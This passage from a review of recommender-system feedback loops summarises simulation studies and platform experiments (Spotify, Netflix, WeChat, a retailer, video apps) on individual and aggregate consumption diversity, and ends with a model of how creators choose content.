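The reserve also guarantees the minor genre a minimum share of exposure, whatever the optimiser does. Half of the reserved fifth always goes to action films, so they can never get less than 10% of exposure. They settle at 33%, because the clicks they attract also bring them a share of the remaining exposure. A smaller reserve protects them less. Romance ends up with 90% of clicks if the service reserves a twentieth of its exposure, and 98% if it reserves a hundredth.

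Exploration can also improve the recommendations. In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2022) simulated 200 items and 4,000 users with fixed tastes. At each step, the system recommended one item to each user, recorded whether they chose it, and retrained. A greedy version always recommended the item it predicted the user was most likely to choose, while another sometimes recommended a random item.

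The greedy version learned slowly because it kept collecting data on a small set of items. Popularity also came to depend partly on luck, so the same item could be a hit in one run and a failure in the next. Adding some random recommendations cut prediction error to a small fraction of the greedy version's. At any point in the run, users had also chosen more items than under any other strategy except one that was given their tastes in advance.

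The size of this benefit depended on how the researchers modelled choice. When they made users' choices much less predictable from their tastes, exploration only very slightly increased the number of items chosen. The simulation also offers every item to every user by the end, so any inequality in exposure is temporary.

### When recommendations change taste

This section has so far assumed that people's interests stay fixed while the record drifts. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied what happens if recommendations change people's interests too. They call a user's interest in an item degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began, so that the user becomes extremely keen on the item or extremely averse to it.

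In their simplest model, interest μ changes each time the user sees the item:

μ(t + 1) = (1 + k) × μ(t) + b

Here k describes how current interest affects later interest, and b is a constant drift. Suppose b is 0 and interest starts at 1. If k is 0.05, interest grows to 11.5 after 50 showings. If k is −0.05, as it might be for someone who gets bored, interest falls to 0.08 and keeps approaching zero. In general, interest settles at a stable level if k is between −2 and 0, and diverges from it exponentially if k is positive. The outcome therefore depends on whether repeated exposure makes people keener or more bored, which the researchers did not measure in real users.

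They also proved a more general result for interest that changes partly at random. If interest above some threshold always has a chance of rising, and interest below it always has a chance of falling, interest will eventually pass any limit. It will also never return if each change is limited in size and the average push outwards stays above some fixed amount at the extremes. Under these conditions, an item that keeps appearing will produce degeneration whichever recommender selects it, and the recommender's design affects only how quickly this happens.

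Jiang and colleagues simulated several recommenders, each choosing five items at a time from a fixed pool of 100 over 5,000 steps. The user's interest in an item changed each time they clicked or didn't click on it. A recommender that knew the user's current interests perfectly and showed the top five caused faster degeneration than two standard learning algorithms that had to explore. Choosing items at random caused the slowest degeneration. Under every recommender except the random one, both the lists and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items.

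Greater accuracy sped up degeneration in this model, because a more accurate system finds the self-reinforcing interests sooner. Adding a little random error to the perfect recommender also sped it up, since the error brought up items that reinforced interest faster than the original top five. Larger errors slowed degeneration.

Adding new items helped more reliably. In a fixed catalogue, at least one item must keep reappearing forever. If the catalogue grows in proportion to time, the system can limit how often it shows each item. At that rate, both learning algorithms stopped degenerating, and the one that explored more stopped even with slower growth. The recommenders with perfect knowledge kept showing the same favourites and degenerated however fast the catalogue grew.

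This kind of narrowing is harder to undo. In the two-genre example, an even split reveals a person's original taste, but if that taste has changed, the split reveals only the new one. However, the model puts no upper limit on interest, so its extremes don't correspond to any particular amount of viewing or listening by a real person.

### Users who grow more alike

A loop can also make users behave more alike, even if their tastes never change. Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items at every step. They compared recommenders based on popularity, item attributes, friends' choices and matrix factorisation, a kind of collaborative filtering that summarises each user and item with a few numbers. As benchmarks, they used random recommendations and an ideal recommender that knew how much each user would value every item.

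At each step, a user picked the item with the highest score, which was the user's own estimate of its value multiplied by a weight for its position in the list. The tenth item had only 16% of the weight of the first. Users knew, on average, 98% of an item's value to them in advance, so the recommenders influenced them almost entirely through the order of the list.

The researchers measured user similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of items two users have both consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. Some overlap is desirable, since people with similar tastes should enjoy some of the same things, so the researchers compared each recommender with the ideal one.

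When a system trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, then drifted back. When it retrained at every step, similarity rose above the ideal level and kept rising, without a matching gain in utility. This happened with every recommender except the random one, whether the researchers compared users with their nearest neighbours or with random users. The difference between training once and retraining repeatedly is good evidence that the feedback loop adds to the homogenisation.

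The users who had become most similar to their neighbours generally got the least utility relative to the ideal. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data to correct for confounding both increased utility and reduced homogenisation.

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues started with about a million real MovieLens ratings by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, simulated users chose films from their recommendations, and the system added those choices to their profiles and retrained. All three algorithms they tested recommended increasingly popular films, and fewer of the available films appeared in anyone's recommendations.

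The recorded genre preferences of men and women also converged. Men had supplied three-quarters of the ratings, and women's profiles changed more than men's. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the system's representation of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves.

They also offer a formula for the growth in popularity. If the record contains D ratings, and users add K choices whose average popularity is higher by θ, the average popularity of the record rises by

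K × θ / (D + K)

When a record of a million ratings gains 10,000 more in one round, it therefore moves by about 1% of the gap. This supports the conclusion from the two-genre example that a long memory slows the loop. But the formula rests on the assumption that the system always recommends items more popular than those in the record, so it does not prove that popularity must keep rising.

### Two simulations that seem to disagree

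*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers to simulate 24 months of shopping. Customers bought from a list of 20 recommendations with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose for themselves from a mixture of best-sellers, their own frequent purchases and unfamiliar products. The researchers retrained each of seven recommenders every month and varied the adoption rate from 0 to 100%.

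They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread equally over products and approaches 1 when nearly all go to one of many. At the end of the run, the average coefficient for individual customers was 11% to 35% lower with full adoption than with none, depending on the recommender, so by this measure recommendations had increased individual diversity. For most recommenders, however, diversity across the whole store fell, by as much as 28%.

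User similarity rose by 110% with LightGCN, a recommender based on the network of links between customers and products, and fell by 33% with NeuMF, which uses a neural network to match them. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular products. NeuMF was the most accurate of the seven recommenders but left collective diversity roughly unchanged, which is evidence against a simple rule that more accurate recommenders homogenise more.

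In a second simulation study, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, the same group (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) called the apparent gain in individual diversity illusory. They simulated 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm, again over 24 monthly retrainings. With most recommenders, higher adoption again went with greater individual diversity at the end of the simulation, though the effect was mild for Amazon. But when they tracked individual diversity over time at each adoption rate, it declined in every case.

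The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a diversity score starts at 60 without recommendations and 70 with them, and that both scores fall ten points over two years, to 50 and 60. Comparing the two groups at the end shows more diversity in the group with recommendations, while following either group over time shows a decline. In the simulation, adoption mostly affected the starting level, and the later decline was similar at every adoption rate.

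The decline is weak evidence against recommenders because it also occurred at an adoption rate of zero. Even without recommendations, 40% of a customer's options came from their own most frequent purchases and another 40% from current best-sellers, so the simulated customers' past purchases already shaped their later options. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing different adoption rates at the same date, and in that comparison the recommender usually raised individual diversity as measured.

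The measure has a serious weakness, though, because it covers only products the customer has already bought. Someone who buys four products, one of them seven times and the others once each, has a Gini coefficient of 0.45. Someone who buys nothing but coffee has a coefficient of 0 and so appears more diverse. Barlacchi and colleagues found a related problem in the Last.fm results. One recommender lowered the individual coefficient mainly by redistributing plays among music people already listened to, with hardly any discovery. Longer histories may also contribute to the decline over time, since they leave more room for repeat purchases.

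Results for the whole system were clearer. On Amazon, one recommender raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 without adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, and three of the eight more than doubled user similarity. On Last.fm, which has a larger and more thinly used catalogue, user similarity rose by at most 15%. In both settings, the growth in concentration slowed over the two years, which suggests a plateau.

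### Which results depend on the assumptions

Some simulations make narrowing almost inevitable. If users can choose only from their recommendations and no new items arrive, items the system stops showing cannot return. The two-genre example without exploration meets both conditions. Two further models give users their own information about what they might like.

In the simulation by Anwar and colleagues, 1,000 users each consume one item in each of 100 rounds, and five new items arrive every round. Users have rough estimates of every item's quality and genre, and treat the recommendation as one more clue. Recommenders based on past consumption still made users more alike by pulling everyone towards the most popular genres. Average variety within each user's consumption barely changed, because mainstream users consumed a narrower range while users with unusual tastes broadened theirs by trying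 popular items.

Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, asked what people would do without a recommender. In their model, each user chooses 20 of 200 items and learns from experience. Someone who enjoys one action film expects to enjoy similar films and tries those next, so their choices narrow even without a recommender. Recommendations tell users about good items elsewhere, which makes each user's choices more varied and different users' choices more alike. The recommender already knows which items are generally good and never retrains, so the model shows the effect of information but not the effect of retraining on its own results.

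| Simulation | Choices beyond the recommendations | Tastes | New items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | None | Change with clicks | In some runs | Interests narrow to a few items unless enough new ones arrive and the system explores |
| Mansoury and colleagues | None | Not modelled | None | Fewer films recommended, and men's and women's profiles converge |
| Burghardt and Lerman | None | Fixed | None | Unequal and unpredictable popularity, which exploration reduces |
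| Chaney and colleagues | New items mixed into the list | Fixed | Ten per step | Users more alike than is ideal |
| Barlacchi and colleagues (2025) and (2026) | Yes, at a set rate | Follow popularity and habit | None | Usually more concentration; effect on user similarity varies |
| Anwar and colleagues | Yes | Fixed | Five per round | Users more alike, with little change within each user |
| Aridor and colleagues | Yes | Fixed, but users learn about items | None | Users more alike, but each more varied |

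Homogenisation of users is the most robust result. It appears with fixed tastes, with new items and with users who have their own information, although some recommenders in the Amazon simulations avoid it. Growing concentration on popular items is also common, but its size varies greatly with the algorithm and the catalogue. The narrowing of individuals is the least robust. It is most extreme when clicks strengthen interest without limit, and it disappears or reverses when people have other ways to find items.

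All these conclusions rest on invented rules for how people choose. Some researchers now replace those rules with language models. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) describes simulated users with a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect on past choices, and uses them to compare newer generative recommenders with traditional ones in the same loop. These simulated users can behave in more varied ways, but the assumption that they resemble real people also needs testing.

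The simulations also don't establish how much a loss of variety would matter to anyone. In the model by Aridor and colleagues, users who did not mind risk and had no recommender were often better off when their consumption was less diverse, because those who had found something good chose similar items, while those who had been disappointed moved to very different ones. But users in this model get the same value from a film whether it is their first of that kind or their twentieth. Chaney's and Anwar's models make the same simplification, so none of the three can capture any harm from monotony itself.

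## What happens to consumption on real platforms

A randomised experiment on a live platform records users' real choices instead of simulating them with invented rules. The platform randomly assigns users to different versions of its recommender, so the groups start out alike on average, and later differences in what they consume very probably come from the recommender. The measured effect depends heavily on what the comparison group receives, which may be a chart of popular items, an older recommender or no recommendations.

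### Narrower listeners, a more even catalogue

The experiment closest to an accuracy-only case took place on Spotify in 2019. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette et al., 2020) describes a two-week test of podcast recommendations whose sole aim was to increase podcast listening. The participants were 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on Spotify.

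Both groups saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. For the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts by predicting which ones each person would follow, based on their music listening and demographics. In the control group, each person saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. The experiment therefore measures the effect of personalisation compared with a popularity chart, and cannot show what people would have done without recommendations.

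Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.90%, from about 77 to about 99 per thousand users. The whole increase came from new listeners. The number of people who tried a podcast rose by 36%, while those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

Holtz and colleagues measured individual diversity by the entropy of each person's listening over 13 categories, such as comedy, true crime and news. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51% lower in the personalised group. That figure is not a causal estimate, because personalisation also changed who became a listener, and the extra listeners may already have had narrower interests. When people who played nothing are included, average entropy is 21% higher in the personalised group, but only because those people have an entropy of zero and personalisation left fewer of them.

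To isolate the effect on individuals, the researchers estimated it for people who would have played a podcast in either group, using age, gender and account age to infer who those people probably were. The entropy of their listening fell by 0.070. That is about a tenth of the difference between listening to one category and splitting evenly between two, which is 0.69 when entropy is calculated with natural logarithms, as it is here.

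Even this estimate is based on little listening, because the people whom personalisation turned into listeners played about 1.5 podcasts each. The result also depends on how podcasters label their shows. "World's Best Parents" has four category tags, so a single play counts as a quarter of a play in each category and gives an entropy of 1.39, while a single play of a podcast with one tag gives zero. Some of the fall could therefore come from recommending podcasts with fewer tags, but the researchers could not determine how much.

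They also reported a 5.96% rise in "aggregate diversity", which measures how much listeners differ from one another by taking the average squared distance between each listener's mix of categories and the average mix. They measured the spread of listening over the catalogue with a Gini coefficient for the 1,000 most popular podcasts, and it fell from 0.692 to 0.642. Listeners became less alike and plays spread more evenly over podcasts, while each listener's range narrowed. The same combination appears in the invented music service where each of three users plays a single genre.

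The narrowing was strongest on the home screen, where the recommendations appeared. The entropy of plays from there was 17.70% lower in the personalised group, compared with 3.31% lower for plays from search, the user's library and other parts of the app. After the test ended, the differences between the groups shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared.

This suggests that the narrowing was reversible, but the exposure had been brief because Spotify hid the row as soon as someone played or followed a podcast. The recommendations also stayed fixed during the test, so the system could not learn from the listening it had caused. A longer experiment with regular retraining might have had more lasting effects. Holtz and colleagues mention a field experiment on a news website by Claussen, Peukert and Sen, who found that personalisation narrowed individual readers' consumption, including in sections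 that were not personalised.

Evidence on music listening is much larger in scale but weaker evidence of causation. Anderson and colleagues analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million Spotify subscribers in July 2019. They calculated two generalist-specialist scores for each person, one for songs found through search, the person's own library or other users' playlists, and one for songs from radio stations, personalised playlists and playlists curated by Spotify. For the vast majority of users, the second kind of listening was less diverse. The researchers published the distribution of scores but no average gap, so the size of the difference is hard to summarise.

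The recommender may not have caused this difference. People may turn on a radio station when they want more of the same and search when they want something different. Programmed listening also includes playlists compiled by human editors. Between July 2018 and July 2019, users whose listening broadened moved away from programmed playlists and radio, but a growing interest in music could have caused both changes. Most people's position between specialist and generalist was fairly stable, with their July 2018 scores having a correlation of 0.72 with their scores a month later and 0.56 with their scores a year later.

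The same researchers also ran a randomised experiment, which measured plays and skips rather than diversity. For one week, they varied the song order in seven decade-themed playlists for 540,000 users of Spotify's free version. Ranking songs by similarity to the user's taste instead of by popularity increased plays by 25.66% for specialists and 10.03% for generalists. If engineers judge a ranking by total plays, listeners with narrow tastes therefore account for a disproportionate share of the apparent improvement.

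### When recommendations concentrate sales

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017; journal version 2019) reports an experiment with 1,138,238 visitors to the Canadian website of a large North American retailer over two weeks in August 2013. About 10% of visitors saw products that other viewers of the same item had also viewed, and another 10% saw products that buyers of the item had also bought. The rest were a control group and saw no recommendations. The retailer retrained both recommenders every three days.

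Both kinds of recommendation made sales across the shop more concentrated. The Gini coefficient for purchases was near 0.8 in every group, but it was significantly higher with recommendations than without them. The increase was larger when the system used purchase data than when it used views. The groups differed greatly in size, which can distort a Gini coefficient because a small group buys fewer of the available products. The researchers corrected for this by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from the control group.

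Niche products sold more with recommendations than without them, but popular products gained even more, so the sellers of niche products lost market share. A network analysis of products bought together suggested that recommendations helped people explore new kinds of products but led similar people to the same ones.

The researchers found no decline in individual diversity, but their measure could hardly have detected one. They calculated each buyer's Gini coefficient over all the products or subcategories in the shop, although buyers made only about 2.5 purchases on average. Anyone who buys two or three things from a huge range has a coefficient near 1, and the average was about 0.998 in every group. The result does not rule out a meaningful loss or gain in diversity for people who shop often.

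The aggregate result matches the prediction in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) that recommenders can lead each person to new products but push many people towards the same ones. Most of the shopping simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues had a similar outcome. The opposite happened to podcasts on Spotify.

Holtz and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences in algorithms, settings and measures. But measurement cannot explain the aggregate results, because both teams calculated Gini coefficients and these moved in opposite directions. The comparison group is a more likely explanation. A chart shows everyone in the same demographic group the same ten podcasts, so almost any personalised list will spread listening more widely. Shoppers without recommendations search and browse, which may already produce considerable variety. A recommender can therefore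 concentrate consumption less than a chart does but more than people's own choices would.

The algorithm probably matters too. The retailer used a standard form of item-based collaborative filtering, which has trouble recommending products with few past views or purchases. A better algorithm needs less data to predict that a less popular item will suit someone.

### How better prediction can spread viewing

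Netflix measures the effect of improving its already advanced recommender by periodically running holdback experiments, which keep some users on an old version of the system while the rest receive every change. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analysed one that included 8,559,252 subscribers and ran for 60 days between February and April 2025. Guy Aridor also co-wrote the earlier paper *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, which predicted that recommendations would make users more alike.

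The updates included new model designs and input data, separate rankers for particular parts of the product, and different weights on actions such as plays and ratings. None of them targeted titles by popularity. The updated system made both recommendations and plays less concentrated, lowering the HHI of recommendations by 5.7% and the HHI of plays by 1.2%.

The reciprocal of the HHI is the number of equally popular titles that would produce the same concentration. If that number had been 100 under the old version, the updates would have raised it to about 106 for recommendations and 101 for plays. Plays changed less, presumably because people also search for titles and continue series they have started.

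The most popular 5% of titles lost share, and most of it went to the next 45%. The least popular half gained very little. Viewing time rose by 0.37%, so the shift away from hits did not reduce engagement. The number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2%, about twice the 0.62% rise in total plays. By this count, individual viewing became slightly more varied, although the extra titles may have been in genres that people already watched.

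Aridor and colleagues explain the result through popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to favour items that already have much interaction data. A title's value to a viewer is its general appeal plus a personal fit. The recommender can estimate general appeal fairly well from overall viewing, but it needs more data to judge fit. When evidence of fit is weak, a cautious system gives it little weight:

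Predicted value = general appeal + reliability × apparent fit

Suppose a blockbuster has a general appeal of 5 and no special fit with a certain viewer. A less popular drama has a general appeal of 3 but a fit of 4 with this viewer, so its true value to them is 7. If the evidence of fit has a reliability of 0.4, the drama's predicted value is 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6, which is below the blockbuster's 5, so the system recommends the blockbuster. If a better model raises the reliability to 0.6, the drama's predicted value rises to 5.4, and the system recommends the drama.

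An obscure film might have a general appeal of 1 and a fit of 6, so it is also worth 7 to the viewer. But because few people have watched it, the reliability might rise only from 0.1 to 0.2. Its predicted value would then rise from 1.6 to 2.2, still far below the blockbuster's. This may be why titles of medium popularity benefited most from Netflix's updates.

Adding up such cases gives the effect on the whole audience. Suppose 100 viewers each receive one recommendation. The blockbuster is the best choice for 50 of them, the drama for 30 and the obscure film for 20. The system identifies all of the blockbuster's fans, but only half of the drama's and a tenth of the obscure film's, and it recommends the blockbuster to everyone else.

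| Recommender | Blockbuster | Drama | Obscure film | HHI of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies 50% of the drama's fans and 10% of the obscure film's | 83 | 15 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Identifies 70% and 15% | 76 | 21 | 3 | 0.62 |
| Identifies everyone's best choice | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.38 |

Greater accuracy raises aggregate diversity here because people have different tastes, which weak predictions had hidden. It doesn't raise individual diversity, since each viewer still receives a single title. This is consistent with Steck's list of ten romances, because other people's lists would be full of other genres.

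The experiment's results are consistent with the mechanism but do not prove it. The researchers built their model to explain the findings together, and they assumed that precision would improve most for titles of medium popularity. Some of the updates also changed the weights on users' actions, so the treatment combined better prediction with a somewhat different objective.

Netflix is not a pure accuracy-only case either, because its system optimises signals such as plays and ratings that the company uses as proxies for whether subscribers stay over the long term. If variety helps to keep subscribers, optimising those signals may already favour some variety. All the researchers worked at Netflix during the project, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that its recommender serves a broad catalogue.

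### What older recommenders would do to Netflix

A 60-day holdback captures only two months of progress. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) used a statistical model to study much larger changes. From 35 days of viewing by about two million US Netflix subscribers, they estimated how likely each person was to watch each of roughly 7,000 titles, with and without a recommendation. They then simulated replacing Netflix's recommender with a simpler one.

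| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in HHI | Change in Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation, the approach Netflix used about ten years earlier | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Engagement here is the probability that someone watches anything on a given day. The popularity list and matrix factorisation would both lower engagement and make viewing much more concentrated, as measured by the HHI. If current viewing were equivalent to 100 equally popular titles, it would be equivalent to 70 under the popularity list and 73 under matrix factorisation. The matrix factorisation result may help explain why the retailer's collaborative filters concentrated sales, since they also belong to an older generation of recommenders.

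The Gini coefficient hardly changes because it reflects inequality across the whole catalogue, including thousands of titles that few people watch. The HHI depends mostly on the largest shares. A list of popular titles can therefore move a lot of viewing to a few titles while barely changing the Gini coefficient.

In this model, random recommendations would lower the concentration of viewing on Netflix, as measured by the HHI, by only 2.5%. Viewers would still know about hits from elsewhere, search for them and often like them. The current system spreads viewing almost as widely as random recommendations would, and it produces much more viewing.

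These outcomes are simulated, so they depend on the model's assumptions. The researchers checked the model against a randomised experiment that made some types of title more prominent and others less prominent, with about a million users in each of eight groups. The model's predictions of which titles gained and lost viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual results. But the experiment's changes were similar in size to those in Netflix's routine tests, and replacing the entire recommender would be far more drastic.

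The researchers also used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, so a well-engineered version might perform better. The viewing data came from people who had already seen Netflix's recommendations, which may have influenced the tastes that the model treats as given. Five of the six researchers were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and Aridor was a paid contractor. The concentration figures describe the whole audience, so they do not show whether an individual's viewing would become more or less varied.

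### What people see and what they choose

A recommender can narrow what people see without narrowing what they choose. In *Algorithms vs. Peers*, Huang, Ji and Lin (2025) tested this in Top Stories, an article recommendation channel on the Chinese social network WeChat. Their two-week experiment randomly assigned 2,141,267 users to three groups. One group received articles selected by an algorithm. The other two received articles their contacts had shared, one with the contacts' endorsements displayed and one without.

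WeChat sorts articles into 60 topics. The researchers counted an article as new to a user if the user had not clicked on anything on the same topic in the previous month. Articles shared by contacts were about 1.3% more likely to be new than those the algorithm selected. But among the articles people clicked on, the share on new topics was 2.82% higher for the algorithm's selections than for shared articles without endorsements. Adding endorsements raised the share for articles from contacts by only 0.68%.

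Overall, the odds that someone would click on an article were about half as high if its topic was new to them. This preference for familiar topics was somewhat weaker in the algorithm's group. This may be because friends share articles on many topics, most of which the reader ignores, while the algorithm offers fewer new topics but chooses ones the reader is more likely to enjoy.

The effects are small, and the measure has limits. Users had clicked on an average of 12.5 articles in the previous month, so most of the 60 topics would count as new even to someone with broad interests. The comparison with friends' choices also can't show whether the algorithm provides less novelty than a recommender designed to provide it. Two of the three researchers had positions at Tencent, which owns WeChat.

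Researchers without access to a platform's internal data can audit it by creating accounts and recording what the platform shows them. In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with AI agents on three Chinese video platforms, Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou. They trained the agents on 1,719 video interactions by two real people, then let them watch videos from new accounts on Bilibili. After 800 videos, the number of categories in a 50-video window had fallen by 20% for one agent and 40% for the other.

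To find out how easily a user could escape such a pattern, the researchers had two agents each watch 400 videos on each of the three platforms, then roughly reverse which kinds they watched for a long time and which they skipped for another 400. They scored the change in categories between the two periods from 0, for no change, to 1, for no overlap. The scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.34 and were highest on Bilibili for both agents. On Bilibili, for example, comedy fell from 17.5% to 6.25% of one agent's videos and several kinds of music video appeared, but some of the old categories remained.

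The audit provides direct evidence that feeds narrow as a platform learns about a new account. But a platform has to show a new user a wide range of videos before it knows what they like, so some narrowing would occur even if the feed eventually settled at a healthy level of variety. The audit also had no comparison account that behaved at random. The agents were only rough copies of the two people. Their predictions of how long one person would watch a video were off by an average of 5.1 seconds, when that person's average viewing time was 7.8 seconds.

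### What these experiments miss

Large platforms rarely run systems that only predict and sort. Netflix arranges its home page in themed rows and sometimes makes random recommendations to learn from the response, while X limits repeated posts by the same author. An experiment that compares two versions of such a system cannot show what would happen without these features. The podcast test on Spotify comes closer because its recommendations had a single aim, but they filled only one row of the app.

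The randomised experiments described so far were also short. They lasted between one week and 60 days, while many people use the same platform for years. If each retraining narrows consumption slightly, a two-week test will capture little of the total. The narrowing could also level off or reverse after the test ends.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform's attempt to get people to go to bed earlier. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. In a randomised test, the promotion increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and usage remained higher for weeks after the campaign.

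The researchers argue that the recommender had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users, so it had little chance of learning that those users liked them. The campaign provided that evidence, and the system kept recommending similar videos afterwards. This supports the earlier argument that a feedback loop can hide a taste and that exploration can reveal it. Spotify's podcast recommender, by contrast, did not learn during its test, and the effects soon faded. A recommender that learns from an experiment can prolong the experiment's effects, and researchers will miss this if they stop measuring when the experiment ends.

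A further problem arises when the treatment and control groups contribute to the same training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives the example of a new algorithm that promotes recent posts. The old algorithm trains on the treatment group's interactions with these posts and becomes better at recommending recent posts to the control group. The difference between the groups then no longer equals the difference between using only the new algorithm and using only the old one.

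*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and Peng, 2023) confirmed in a large experiment on a global recommender that estimates of algorithms' effects are distorted when the algorithms being tested share data. A platform can reduce this distortion by training each algorithm only on data from its own group, but each then has less data to learn from. If a diversity-reducing algorithm shares its data with the control version, consumption may narrow in both groups, and the measured loss of diversity will then be too small.

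Changes that affect every user are harder still to detect. Suppose recommendations have reduced the average user's listening from ten genres a month to eight over several years. A new version then reduces it to 7.8 in the treatment group, while the control group stays at eight. The experiment correctly measures a loss of 2.5%, but the total loss since the beginning is 22%. Comparing the two groups can't reveal the earlier decline because it happened in both.

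Pappalardo and colleagues point out that the choices of people in a treatment group affect people in the control group, for example when someone tells a friend about a series. Both groups also choose from the same catalogue, so comparing them cannot show whether creators have changed what they make.

Comparing people before and after they join a platform avoids some of these problems. In a study that Anderson and colleagues cite, Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg followed a panel of music listeners and found that adopting a streaming service increased both the amount and the diversity of their listening. But new subscribers gain access to millions of songs as well as a recommender, so the catalogue could make their listening more diverse overall even if the recommendations had the opposite effect.

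Pappalardo and colleagues note that platforms routinely run controlled experiments but restrict outside researchers' access to the results. Most of the large experiments described here involved the platform's own staff, so companies had considerable influence over which questions researchers asked and which findings they could publish.

### Individual and aggregate diversity

The best evidence that recommendations narrow what individuals consume comes from podcasts, where the estimated loss of diversity was modest and followed only two weeks of exposure. The aggregate results depend on what recommendations are compared with. Personalisation spreads consumption more evenly than a popularity chart does, but basic collaborative filtering made sales more concentrated than they were with no recommendations. Only the podcast and retail experiments had a diversity index for both individuals and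 the whole group, and the retail index was too insensitive to show whether individual consumption narrowed.

| Study | Comparison | Individual diversity | Aggregate diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues, podcasts | Personalised recommendations against a demographic chart, randomised | Lower: entropy down 11.51% among listeners, with a smaller set of listeners supporting a causal effect | Higher: Gini coefficient down from 0.692 to 0.642 |
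| Anderson and colleagues, music | Programmed against self-directed listening, association only | Lower for the vast majority of users | Not measured |
| Lee and Hosanagar, retail | Collaborative filtering against no recommendations, randomised | No fall detected, but the measure was insensitive | Lower: Gini coefficient significantly higher |
| Aridor and colleagues, Netflix | Updated against older recommender, randomised | 1.2% more titles per person; variety of genres not measured | Higher: HHI of plays down 1.2% |
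| Zielnicki and colleagues, Netflix | Current against simpler recommenders, simulated from real viewing | Not measured | Higher than with matrix factorisation or a popularity list, slightly lower than with random titles |
| Huang and colleagues, WeChat | Algorithm against articles shared by contacts, randomised | Fewer new topics shown, but 2.82% more among the articles clicked | Not measured |
| Zhao and colleagues, Bilibili | Later against earlier recommendations to the same simulated users | Lower: 20% and 40% fewer categories shown | Not measured |

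## How creators change what they make

In the experiments on consumption, the treatment and control groups chose from the same catalogue. Over longer periods the catalogue changes too, because creators see which of their songs, videos or headlines attract an audience and make more like them. If a ranking leaves something out, creators may stop supplying it, and then even users who look for it can't find it.

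*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) gives an example in which the missing dimension is quality. If a platform shows viewers anything from their preferred category, creators get the same audience whether or not they make an effort, so they stop trying. Requiring a minimum quality restores the incentive. It is less clear that variety would disappear in the same way, since a creator can gain by serving an audience that others neglect.

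### Two creators and two audiences

Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, worked out when creators cluster on one kind of content and when they specialise. Each creator makes one item. If the items are films with r units of romance and a units of action, the quality of a film is √(r² + a²), and its genre is the balance between r and a. The recommender knows everyone's tastes and shows each user the film with the highest value to them. A creator earns 1 for each user won and pays a one-off production cost:

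Profit = users won − quality^β

The exponent β is at least 1 and sets how steeply costs rise with quality.

Suppose there are two creators and two equal-sized audiences, each counted as one user. One audience values only romance and the other only action. A film with one unit of only romance or only action costs 1, so making a separate film for each audience costs 2. A single film with one unit of each has a quality of √2 and costs 2^(β/2). When β is below 2, the combined film costs less than the two separate ones, and both creators make the same half-and-half mixture. When β is above 2, the combined film costs more, and the creators make different mixtures.

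Neither creator can settle on one film, because a rival who knew about it could make a slightly better one and take its audience. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, both choose their films partly at random.

Below the threshold, creators choose the quality of their films at random. A creator who spends c, anywhere from 0 to 2, has a c/2 chance of making the better film and winning both audiences. The expected income is 2 × c/2 = c, which only covers the spending, so competition reduces the average profit to zero.

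Above the threshold, both creators make films of the same quality, R, at a cost of 2/β, and randomise over the mixture. One film always has more romance and the other more action, so each creator wins exactly one audience:

Profit = 1 − 2/β

The two creators choose the mixture so that r²/R² is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A film's expected audience is then (r² + a²)/R², which depends on its quality but not its mixture, so neither creator has a reason to favour one genre.

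| β | Cost of one film with a unit of each | Cost of two separate films | What creators make | Average spending | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 | The same mixture | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | Different mixtures | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 16 | 2 | Different mixtures | 0.25 | 0.75 |

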